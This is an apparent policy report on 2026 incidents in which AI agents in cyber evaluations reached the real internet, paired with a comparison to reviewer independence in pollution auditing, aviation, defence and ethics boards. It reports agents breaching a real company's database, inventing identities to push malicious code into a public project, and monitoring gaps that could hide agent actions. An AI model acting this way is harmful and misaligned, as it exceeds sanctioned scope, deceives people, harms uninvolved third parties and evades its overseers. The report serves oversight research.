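In the tests linked to Irregular, a company that builds and helps run cybersecurity tests, a misunderstanding had left the machines online while the models' instructions described an offline simulation. So the models didn't have to break out of anything. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that neither company knew about the mistake until Anthropic went looking for it.

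Anyone who logged in to one of the machines and opened a public web page would have found the fault in a minute, but no document would have revealed it. Anthropic agrees that checking the internet paths before the runs and watching the logs during them would have helped.

Anthropic began its search on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and reviewed 141,006 runs. It found three incidents across six runs, or about one affected run in 23,500. Four of the six affected the same organisation. A reviewer who read 1,000 transcripts at random would have had roughly a 4% chance of opening one of the six. She would have had to read about 15,400 for an even chance, and a connectivity test on the affected machines would have been far quicker.

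A targeted search also worked well. Anthropic found suspicious transcripts on the first day and had identified all three incidents by the next. The earliest dated from April and had gone unnoticed for about three months. The two victims that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed the incidents either. This is good evidence that the developer could find the fault once it looked, and also evidence that it didn't look until a competitor's accident prompted it to.

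The invented target was a separate mistake. In the most damaging incident, the exercise's fictional company had the same name as a real company's domain. When the model couldn't reach the fictional target, it found the real company and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. The instructions set no limits on where it could look. A reviewer could have caught both faults by searching for the name and asking which systems were out of bounds. The author could also have used a domain ending that internet standards reserve for testing, which no real company can register.

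OpenAI had a similar case. According to its account, quoted in Willison (2026), an Irregular test was connected to the internet by mistake. The fictional target's name matched a real domain, and the model exploited the real website. Anthropic had told Irregular about its own findings on 27 July, and OpenAI says Irregular notified it on 29 July. Because both developers used the same testing company, they were exposed to the same kind of mistake, but a discovery at one could also quickly lead to a warning at the other.

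Two organisations were already involved, so the failures don't show that Anthropic needed an outsider. Each organisation seems to have relied on an assumption that nobody was responsible for checking. They lacked a named person who had to confirm that the machines were offline before the first run.

### An open connection that everyone knew about

AISI's case is different because it deliberately gave its machines internet access, so that agents could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of one cybersecurity challenge in July, using seven models and two simulated networks. AISI also had the developers' misuse filters switched off. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure the person reviewing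 it.

The running configuration largely matched AISI's decision, so testing the connection would only have confirmed that internet access was on. The fault was in the decision and was visible in the specification. AISI says it already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations, so a reviewer who compared this specification with the others should have noticed the exception.

A separate reviewer might still have approved the open access and disabled filters, which AISI describes as common practice in frontier testing. AISI had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and admits that it didn't revisit that judgment quickly enough.

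| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| The other five | 44 | 0 | 0% |

These runs don't give a reliable rate for each model, partly because later agents found and used material that an earlier one had left online. But they show why approval for one model shouldn't carry over to another. If AISI's permission had expired when it added a more capable model, someone would have had to reconsider the internet connection.

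A trial by a human expert might have exposed a smaller fault, which was that errors in some task instructions led agents to believe they couldn't finish without going outside the intended scope. AISI now plans to check that each task has a legitimate solution. It doesn't think the errors explain all the misbehavior, because agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions.

A separate reviewer did catch the worst attempt, although he wasn't one of AISI's reviewers. The software project required a person to approve proposed changes, and that person refused the malicious code despite pressure from fake accounts. This is only one case, and reviewing code isn't the same as reviewing a sandbox. Still, he had the exact change in front of him and the power to reject it, which many containment reviewers lack.

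AISI's general security monitoring raised the alarm on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began. Staff stopped the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour. AISI concedes that purpose-built monitoring could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner.

### September, after the repairs

In its August report, OpenAI promised much tighter limits. It would let research jobs connect only to approved destinations and put two independent layers of network control around high-risk work. The report also warned that agents could find even a single misconfiguration in an otherwise perfect environment.

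A harmless test lookup is meant to expose faults like the misconfigured name-lookup service that let a model in training reach the internet in September. To catch that fault, a reviewer would have had to run the test after the mistake was made, and the published accounts don't appear to give that date. A test before launch should have caught it if the service was wrong from the start, but if somebody changed the service later, the reviewer would have approved it in good faith before the fault existed.

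According to OpenAI's own report, gaps can appear when several seemingly unrelated changes combine over days or weeks. OpenAI was developing tools that would use its models to test the research environment regularly. For this fault, an hourly automated test would probably have been more useful than a quarterly review by a distinguished outsider.

In August, OpenAI had the security company CrowdStrike check key findings about the July break-in and help identify improvements. Nothing published shows that CrowdStrike tested the lookup service, so the September lapse doesn't prove that the company missed anything. The lapse does show the danger of treating outside advice on a repair as approval of everything that runs afterwards.

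Detection had improved a great deal. In July, OpenAI took 12 days after the agents regained internet access to realise that the agents might have broken into Hugging Face. In September, the monitoring flagged the model within 15 minutes. Those figures come from OpenAI, and the incidents weren't equally complicated, but the difference is large enough to be encouraging.

### What METR and Redwood found in the monitoring

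METR and Redwood Research's three-week examination of OpenAI's internal monitoring is the closest thing to a direct test of separate reviewers. The researchers could read internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. They estimated how much agent activity the monitoring covered and looked for ways an agent could disable or avoid it. Their summary came out on 22 October.

The AI safety group METR found several flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system. The Straits Times reports that one exploit could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitors. Another weakness could have let OpenAI's coding agents bypass security restrictions and act with the full permissions of the person using them. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* adds that two settings could switch off monitoring for new agents.

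The researchers also looked at OpenAI's internal agents that ran on GPT-5.5 or a stronger model. By their estimate, the monitoring system could cover only about 75% to 94% of those agents' traffic. The other 6% to 25% lay outside the system, however well the monitors worked. A reviewer who read only the description of the monitors could have missed this gap, because finding it requires comparing the list of monitored jobs with everything that is running.

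This is decent evidence that separate reviewers with enough access find faults that the developer has left in place. It doesn't show that the reviewers had to come from outside the company. Two OpenAI engineers with three free weeks and the same instructions might have found as much, but nobody ran that comparison. The researchers also showed what agents could do in principle, which isn't evidence that any agent had done it.

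OpenAI reports fixing its production safeguards, but those fixes are still unverified, and it is unclear whether any weaknesses that affected only research systems were fixed. The findings describe the monitoring as it stood on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was expanding it during the review, so anyone signing for it in October would have needed to test it again.

An examination like this one a few months earlier might have reduced the damage at Hugging Face, because a simple count of unmonitored jobs could have shown how poorly the monitoring covered research tests. But better monitoring wouldn't have removed the package service's connection to the internet, and people had already seen some alerts and decided to continue.

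### When the outsider runs the test

Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that AISI and another independent tester disclosed their incidents on the same day in August. Meta's breach was also blamed on an outside tester's misconfiguration. Organisations like these might review a developer's specification, so their own failures are relevant to whether a separate reviewer would have helped.

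AISI's case weakens the idea that an outsider is automatically more careful. AISI had no product launch to meet, yet it left a risky permission in place for too long. If a developer had asked AISI in June to review a cyber test with open internet access, AISI might well have approved it, since it was running one itself. A reviewer from another organisation adds less if they share the developer's assumptions.

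However, these organisations failed while running tests, which is weak evidence of how well they would check tests run by others. People often notice problems in another team's setup that they have stopped seeing in their own, and METR and Redwood found weaknesses at OpenAI when they had time to look. Whoever runs the test, someone else should also check the sandbox. Anthropic could have tested Irregular's machines, and another institute could have questioned AISI's open connection.

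A developer that hires a testing company should also settle who signs for each part of the specification. The company that runs the machines is best placed to show that they are offline. The developer knows which model it is sending, so it should judge whether being offline is enough to contain it.

### Who approved each setup

None of the main public accounts appears to identify the person or body that approved the setup before it failed, even by role.

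OpenAI's technical report describes what the controls were meant to do, but it doesn't appear to identify who accepted a shared package service with an internet connection. The on-call staff who advised against stopping the run in June were responding to an alert and may not have been involved in the original approval. The report says that cyber tests resumed on 7 July, but not who allowed it. Its action plan promises to clarify who can pause an activity and who can approve its return, so this authority was probably unclear at the time. The report describes OpenAI's safety committees as reviewers of the repairs. The identity of the approver in September's lapse also seems to be unpublished.

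Anthropic names Irregular as its partner but doesn't say who signed off on the test machines. It says it is following a "blameless postmortem culture" and approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible. Avoiding blame is a good way to get honest accounts from staff, who may hide mistakes if they expect punishment. But a company could publish the approver's role without a name. "An engineer on the project approved it, and nobody else reviewed it" would blame no one and answer the most important question, which is whether there was a separate reviewer. Piracy Monitor's *AI agents caught engaging in impersonation, social engineering, embedding malicious code* reports that Irregular has promised a white paper, which could include its own account of the approval.

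AISI's incident report gives the reasons for the open connection but doesn't identify who approved it. A public institute has less reason than a company to keep this private, and disclosing that a team leader or a committee approved internet access wouldn't help an attacker.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a six-day independent investigation of the July break-in that tried to understand the agents' behaviour, not to review the containment specification. In the same report, Greenblatt says OpenAI defined the period studied, which ran from 7 to 13 July. That period began after the June alert and the rebuilding of the package service, by which time people at OpenAI had made some of the most important decisions.

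METR says OpenAI redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where noted in the report. That is reassuring about the questions METR studied, but it doesn't answer questions outside the assignment. A commenter on LessWrong's page for the report wanted a neutral investigator with the access and editorial independence of the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. Such an investigator could ask for approvals as well as agent transcripts. California's lawsuit might eventually make some of OpenAI's records public too.

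Until then, nobody outside the company can tell whether there was no separate reviewer or there was one who missed the fault. Requiring a second signature would be an obvious improvement if nobody outside the project had looked at the package service. But if three people had already approved it, adding a fourth would probably achieve little, and the company should spend the time on a safer design.

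### Records for every run

After the July break-in, METR asked companies to log incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the investigations. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR mainly wants to know what motives drove the agents and how training produced those motives. Those questions are important, but judging whether a separate reviewer would have caught the failures requires different records.

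| What to store for each run | What it could have settled in 2026 |
|---|---|
| The exact specification and live settings, including changes during the run | Whether Irregular's machines were online from the start |
| Each approver's role and claim, with any objections | Whether anyone outside the project accepted OpenAI's package service |
| The tests before launch and their results | Whether anybody tried to open a public web page from the machines |
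| The model version and the abilities the approver assumed | When AISI last reconsidered open internet access |
| Each alert, who judged it and why | What the on-call staff knew on 27 June |
| Any decision to restart, with the evidence for it | Who allowed OpenAI's tests to resume on 7 July |

OpenAI's new rule requiring an approved safety justification for a research job could produce some of these records, provided the company stores the settings with the justification. The records should be cheap to store. At one megabyte a run, those for all 141,006 runs that Anthropic searched would total about 141 gigabytes, less than many laptops hold, and runs with identical settings could share a copy. It would be harder to make sure that the records come from the live machines and that the project can't edit them afterwards.

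The records should include the setups that reviewers rejected. Published incidents show only the faults that got through, so a reviewer who stopped nine dangerous runs and missed the tenth looks like a failure. A company should keep the original specification, the objection and the corrected version together, so that an investigator can check whether the objection was justified.

Even with complete records, a simple comparison of reviewed and unreviewed runs could mislead, because companies will probably send their most dangerous tests for extra review, and those may fail more often despite it. For low-risk runs, a company could choose half at random for a second review, then have another team test all of them and count the faults remaining in each half. That would measure what the second reviewer adds without waiting for an agent to escape.

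The company also has to keep records of runs in which nothing seems to have gone wrong. An incident log starts when somebody notices a problem, and Anthropic didn't notice its earliest cases for about three months. It could find them in July because it still had the transcripts.

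## Do reviewers stay independent and competent? Evidence from other industries

Economists have run a randomised comparison of pollution auditors that tests whether it matters who chooses and pays the reviewer, which AI companies and their critics dispute. Nobody appears to have run one on containment reviewers. Aviation, defence contracting and medical research offer no experiment as clean, but they have long experience of delegated approval, self-assessment and internal committees, including some failures that investigators examined closely.

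### Auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the more polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to hire a certified private auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures the pollution in the factory's waste water and smoke, and reports to the state regulator. As safeguards, the court that set up the scheme required audit teams to renew their certification every two years and barred firms from auditing the same factory more than three years in a row. Auditors who filed a false report could lose the right to audit.

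But the factory still chose and paid the auditor. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000. With fees that low, many auditors probably weren't taking all the readings they reported.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help. Their sample had 473 factories. They left 240 under the old rules and changed four things for the other 233, which they had picked at random:

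- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the colleges' earned 52,500 rupees an audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

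Near the end of the second year, the colleges also checked some of the factories that were still under the old rules, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports with independent measurements in both groups.

| Measure | Factory hires the auditor | Auditor assigned and paid centrally |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Smoke particle readings just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
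| Smoke particle readings just under the limit, according to the colleges | 19% | 14% |

Under the old rules, auditors reported only 7% of smoke particle readings as above the limit, while the colleges reported 59%. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, although some auditors still skewed their numbers slightly.

Some audit firms worked in both groups at the same time, and they reported more honestly at the factories with the new rules, where somebody else chose, paid and checked the auditors. Better auditors therefore can't explain the result. This weakens the case of a developer that defends its choice of assessor by pointing to the assessor's good character.

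Pollution fell too, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly in waste water. A few extremely dirty factories account for part of that drop, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers limit their influence. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. This may be because the regulator rarely took severe action over small violations. Its records show that it threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases when a factory was less than 50% over the limit, but in more than 70% of cases when a factory exceeded the limit tenfold. The factories that cleaned up were the dirtiest ones, which had the most to fear from an honest report. At a company where nobody acts on the findings, an honest containment reviewer would probably have as little effect as the auditors had on factories slightly over the limit.

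The experiment can't show which of the four changes produced the effect, because the researchers introduced them together. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus had an effect of its own, but that comparison wasn't randomised. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate benefits of $7,300 per factory against costs of $1,300. They also warn that over a longer period the colleges might start colluding with the auditors.

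For AI agents, the lesson applies best to checking whether the running settings match the specification. A second reviewer can repeat a connection test much as a college repeats a smoke reading. If a random fifth of reviews are repeated, a reviewer who signs ten without looking has a 1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 89% chance of having at least one of them checked. The second reviewer would need a stored copy of the settings, because the live ones may have changed since the first review. The typical repeat visit in Gujarat came ten days after the audit, and a laboratory that makes 40 changes each working day would make about 300 in that time.

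Paying reviewers for accuracy would work badly for the claim that the limits are adequate. No instrument measures whether an agent could take over a package mirror, so the bonus would reward reviewers for guessing what the next reviewer will say. Changing who pays the reviewers would also probably help less in AI, because there is no evidence that AI assessors falsify results at a rate close to that found in Gujarat. The pressure on them is milder and mostly concerns the scope of the review, the wording of the findings and whether they will be invited back.

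In each year of the experiment, roughly 30% of the factories filed no audit, and the researchers suspect that under the old rules these included especially dirty factories. A deployment gate would prevent people from skipping review this way, since an agent without a signed specification couldn't start.

### Independence by degrees in IEC 61508

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic systems that prevent accidents, sets out how independent a reviewer must be. Each safety function, such as closing a valve when the pressure in a tank gets too high, is given a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4 based on how much risk it has to remove. Each step up cuts the tolerated rate of failure by a factor of ten. Yokogawa's *Functional Safety Assessments*, which draws on the 2010 edition, explains that assessors must be more independent of the project as the level rises.

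| Level | Least independent assessor allowed | Preferred assessor, if different |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | Independent person | |
| SIL 2 | Independent person | Independent department |
| SIL 3 | Independent department | Independent organisation |
| SIL 4 | Independent organisation | |

Even at the lowest level, the designer can't be the only assessor. Self-certification is appropriate only for functions that have no safety role and therefore get no level.

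*Programmable Electronic Mining Systems* (Sammarco and Fries, 2003) is guidance for the US mining industry, based partly on the standard. It defines an independent person as someone separate from the activities and direct responsibilities being assessed. A peer safety reviewer would qualify. An independent department must be separate from the departments that did the work.

According to IEC guidance reproduced in Omron's *Is There Any Correlation Between The Level Of Independence Required*, a skilled group inside the company may count as an "independent organisation" if its management and other resources are separate from the developers'. A small firm may have to hire an outsider just to find one independent person. A large AI developer could therefore try to meet the top level of independence with its own staff. OpenAI would have had a harder time arguing that its own staff qualified after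 July 2026, when its head of safety began reporting to an executive who also managed research.

Nobody appears to have assigned these levels to containment specifications, but the idea is easy to apply to them. In the table below, the choice of reviewer depends on who would be hurt if containment failed.

| Agent | Worst plausible result of an escape | Reviewer by analogy |
|---|---|---|
| Sorts public data in a disposable virtual machine with no network connection or credentials | Damage to the developer's own machines | A qualified colleague outside the project |
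| Fixes bugs in the developer's internal code and can reach a few approved sites | Leaked code or customer data | A security department with separate management |
| Attacks practice software with its refusals off and can reach a package mirror | Break-ins at companies that never agreed to the test | An outside organisation |

Where the standard allows a choice of two assessors, it favours the more independent one if the design is new or complex, or if the team has little experience with similar systems. All three conditions usually hold for an advanced agent, so a company should lean towards the more independent assessor when in doubt. An agent can also move up the table even if its task stays the same, for example when a more capable model replaces the old one.

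*Functional Safety and IEC 61508*, a university text by Lundteigen, describes a modest assessment in which one or two people prepare for a few days, then spend a day or two on site spot-checking the main documents and questioning staff. The process-industry version of the standard requires one assessment before start-up, and others follow at intervals, for example every five years. An AI laboratory will replace its models many times in five years, so only the start-up assessment transfers directly to AI.

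The standard's mathematics transfers even less well to AI agents. Engineers calculate part of the risk from how often valves and sensors have failed, but an agent, unlike a valve, might search for ways around its controls. According to Lundteigen, one certifier suggests 30 million hours of use, across at least ten applications, before relying on a product's record in the field. A hundred thousand copies of an agent would reach that total in under two weeks. But the next model would make the record obsolete, and millions of hours without incident on ordinary tasks would reveal little about what the agent does when it can't solve a task.

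The levels also reflect experienced engineers' judgement more than any experiment, and engineers don't all agree on them. ABB, which makes industrial control systems, points out that the process industries' version of the standard is more relaxed about independence and doesn't tie it to the SIL. Few empirical studies support safety cases either, as Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *Safety cases for frontier AI*. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) warn in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that a badly made safety case becomes a rubber stamp.

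### Boeing's delegated inspectors

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets employees of aircraft manufacturers approve some work on its behalf. The manufacturer still pays them while they check test plans, engineering data and compliance with particular safety rules. The FAA decides how much to delegate and issues the final certificate. According to the US transportation department's inspector general, the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the 737 MAX to Boeing by November 2016.

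Two of these aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a program called MCAS, which relied on a single sensor at a time, repeatedly pushed the nose down after that sensor gave false readings. During development, Boeing had raised the maximum distance MCAS could move the tail surface from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees per activation. Some FAA flight test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers did not. In containment terms, the configuration had drifted from the version the reviewers understood.

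Boeing employees who were delegated a regulator's authority still felt pressure from their employer. In a 2016 company survey that congressional investigators later made public, 39% of respondents had felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. The survey measured perceptions, so it can't show how many approvals the pressure changed.

In 2019 the FAA's acting head told senators that taking all the work back would require roughly 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. Money wouldn't have solved the whole problem, because the FAA had to learn about the new design from Boeing's engineers. An international panel of aviation authorities concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess it independently.

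Congress kept delegation but changed its terms in December 2020. The FAA must now approve each employee whom a large manufacturer selects for delegated work. The law also bans managers from interfering with these employees, assigns them FAA advisers, and requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information. The FAA must check a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before delegating approval of critical design features. In 2024 an expert panel created by the law found that Boeing's reorganisation had reduced the opportunities for retaliation, but that managers could still retaliate through pay and furlough rankings.

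AI companies could copy parts of this. An outside body could approve the appointment and dismissal of a containment reviewer who remains the company's employee, which would give the reviewer some protection without requiring an outsider to learn the system. The rule about assumptions is also useful. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react quickly and correctly, and the coding agent's specification similarly assumes that the agent can't break the mirror. Someone outside the project should test an assumption like that before the company signs for anything that depends on it.

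The comparison with aviation has limits. The 737 MAX took more than five years from launch to certification, and the FAA judged it against a large body of established rules. Airliners also became much safer over decades when manufacturers' staff did much of the approving, so two crashes don't prove that delegation generally fails. They show what can happen when the company changes the system and the people with independent authority don't hear about it.

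### Self-scores in defence contracting

American defence contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified information must follow NIST SP 800-171, a list of 110 security requirements. For years they mostly assessed their own compliance. In 2019 the Pentagon's inspector general reported that the contractors it audited didn't consistently apply basic controls, such as requiring more than a password to log in.

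In a later case, the contractor MORSECORP gave itself a score of 104 on a scale that runs from −203 to 110. An outside consultant then put the correct score at −142. The company took almost a year to correct its score, and by then it had received a government subpoena. In 2025 it paid $4.6 million to settle the Justice Department's claims. Prosecutors choose bad cases, so this gap of 246 points isn't typical. But most of the requirements are matters of fact that anyone with access could check, and the self-assessment was still far off, so even a simple checklist doesn't make self-assessment reliable.

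The Pentagon's replacement, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), requires a more independent assessor for more sensitive information, somewhat like IEC 61508. Contractors at the lowest level still assess themselves every year. Most of those with more sensitive information will need an accredited outside assessor every three years, and government assessors handle the highest level. A senior company official must also affirm every year that the company still complies, so the official can't hold the assessor responsible for changes made since the last assessment.

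The Pentagon estimated that outside certification would cost a small contractor about $105,000 over three years, compared with about $37,000 for self-assessment. Neither figure includes the cost of meeting the requirements. Paying $105,000 would make little difference to a frontier laboratory, but it could hurt a startup that builds agents.

Finding enough assessors has been harder. When CMMC began to appear in contracts in November 2025, six years after the Pentagon announced the programme, there were fewer than 100 accredited assessment firms for tens of thousands of contractors. If 75,000 contractors each needed an assessment every three years, 100 firms would each have to complete 250 a year, or about one every working day.

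Frontier AI has only a handful of developers, so it needs far fewer assessors, but those assessors need rarer skills. A containment reviewer has to keep up with what new models can break, and has no equivalent of the published list of 110 items that a CMMC assessor uses to check a contractor. A shared checklist would still help with routine work, such as confirming that a machine is offline, and would leave the scarce experts free to judge whether the containment is adequate.

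### Ethics and biosafety committees

Universities and hospitals have more experience with internal review than any AI company. In the United States, an institutional review board must approve most federally regulated research on people before it starts. The board needs at least five members, including a nonscientist and someone with no other connection to the institution. Biosafety committees, which review work with engineered organisms, need at least two outside members. These committees can block a study, which is more power than most AI review bodies have.

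These boards can be slow and inconsistent. In 2006 the physician Lee Green and colleagues reported on submitting one observational study to the boards of 43 veterans' clinics. One board required no review, 10 gave the study a quick review, 31 required a full one and one rejected it as too risky. The approvals took about 4,680 hours of staff time over 19 months. The study was low-risk, and the boards can't all have been right about it. Since 2020, US rules have required a single board to review most federally funded studies that run at several sites. A company could similarly have one committee review a containment template for all its teams.

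It is much less clear whether the boards protect people. In a 2011 review of the research, Abbott and Grady found many studies of delay and variation but none that measured how well boards protected participants. In 2023, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) was still recommending that federal agencies work out how to measure the boards' effectiveness. Boards may well prevent harm by stopping dangerous studies or discouraging researchers from proposing them, but this would leave little evidence. AI companies will have the same problem unless they keep the specifications that reviewers reject.

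The GAO had already tried a more direct test in 2009, when its investigators invented a medical company and a risky surgical gel, then submitted a fake study to three commercial review boards. Two rejected it, and the third approved it unanimously. Three boards are too few to give a failure rate, but the method is cheap and would work well for testing containment reviewers. The boards were independent of the applicant in the ordinary sense, but they depended on applicants for fees, and a board known for refusing studies might lose customers, as a strict auditor might have in Gujarat.

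Evidence about biosafety committees is thinner. In 2006 a worker at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease, in a laboratory that studied it, and the university didn't report the infection as the law required. A small campaign group discovered it the next year through a public records request. Federal officials then suspended the university's research on dangerous pathogens, and the university later paid a $1 million penalty. Having an internal committee didn't ensure that the university reported the accident. Private AI companies don't have to answer public records requests, so their reviewers need some other way to report a serious objection outside the company.

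A bacterium can escape by accident, such as through a torn glove, but an AI agent could also look for gaps in the safety rules. Research protocols change no more than once every few months, so a biosafety board that meets monthly can keep up. An agent's settings change so often that a containment committee meeting monthly would mostly review settings no longer in use.

### Paying and assigning containment reviewers

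Gujarat is the only one of these cases with experimental evidence on payment. Its method would need some changes for AI.

| In Gujarat | For containment reviewers |
|---|---|
| Random assignment of auditors | A body outside the developers' control draws the reviewer from a qualified list |
| Flat fee from a central fund | Developers pay into a fund in advance, and the fee doesn't depend on the result |
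| Repeat checks on a random fifth of readings | A second reviewer repeats a fifth of the tests on stored settings |
| Bonus for accuracy | A bonus for finding planted faults, since adequacy has no measured right answer |
| Two-year trial | Assignments of a year or two, so that reviewers can learn the system |

Reviewers on longer assignments may grow close to the staff they work with. Duflo and colleagues nevertheless think such assignments may make sense where an auditor needs a lot of time to learn a client's business, as a reviewer at a frontier laboratory surely would. The repeat checks would be manageable, because repeating a fifth of the reviews in full adds only about a fifth to the work.

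Reputation helps deter assessors from favoring a client, particularly when an industry has only a few assessors and everyone knows them, but it may not be enough. Duflo and colleagues cite research comparing the ratings that two credit agencies gave the same companies. One agency charged the companies it rated, while the other charged investors. The gap between their ratings was wider where the first agency plausibly had more business at stake.

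Reforms of this kind are rare, even where the conflict of interest is well known. Three former chairmen of the US securities regulator supported compulsory rotation of company auditors around the time of the 2002 accounting reforms, but Congress didn't adopt it. In every audit market Duflo and colleagues knew of in 2013, the audited party hired the auditor directly. Brundage and colleagues want AI companies and auditors to urgently explore other ways of paying for audits. It should be easier to change the arrangement now, while only a few pilot contracts need rewriting, than after an industry has grown up around it.

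Random assignment requires several assessors who can do the same job, and the AI industry doesn't have them yet. Choosing at random among OpenAI's four current assessors might send specialists in the internal workings of models to inspect a firewall. Repeat checks require only two competent reviewers, so they could start before random assignment.
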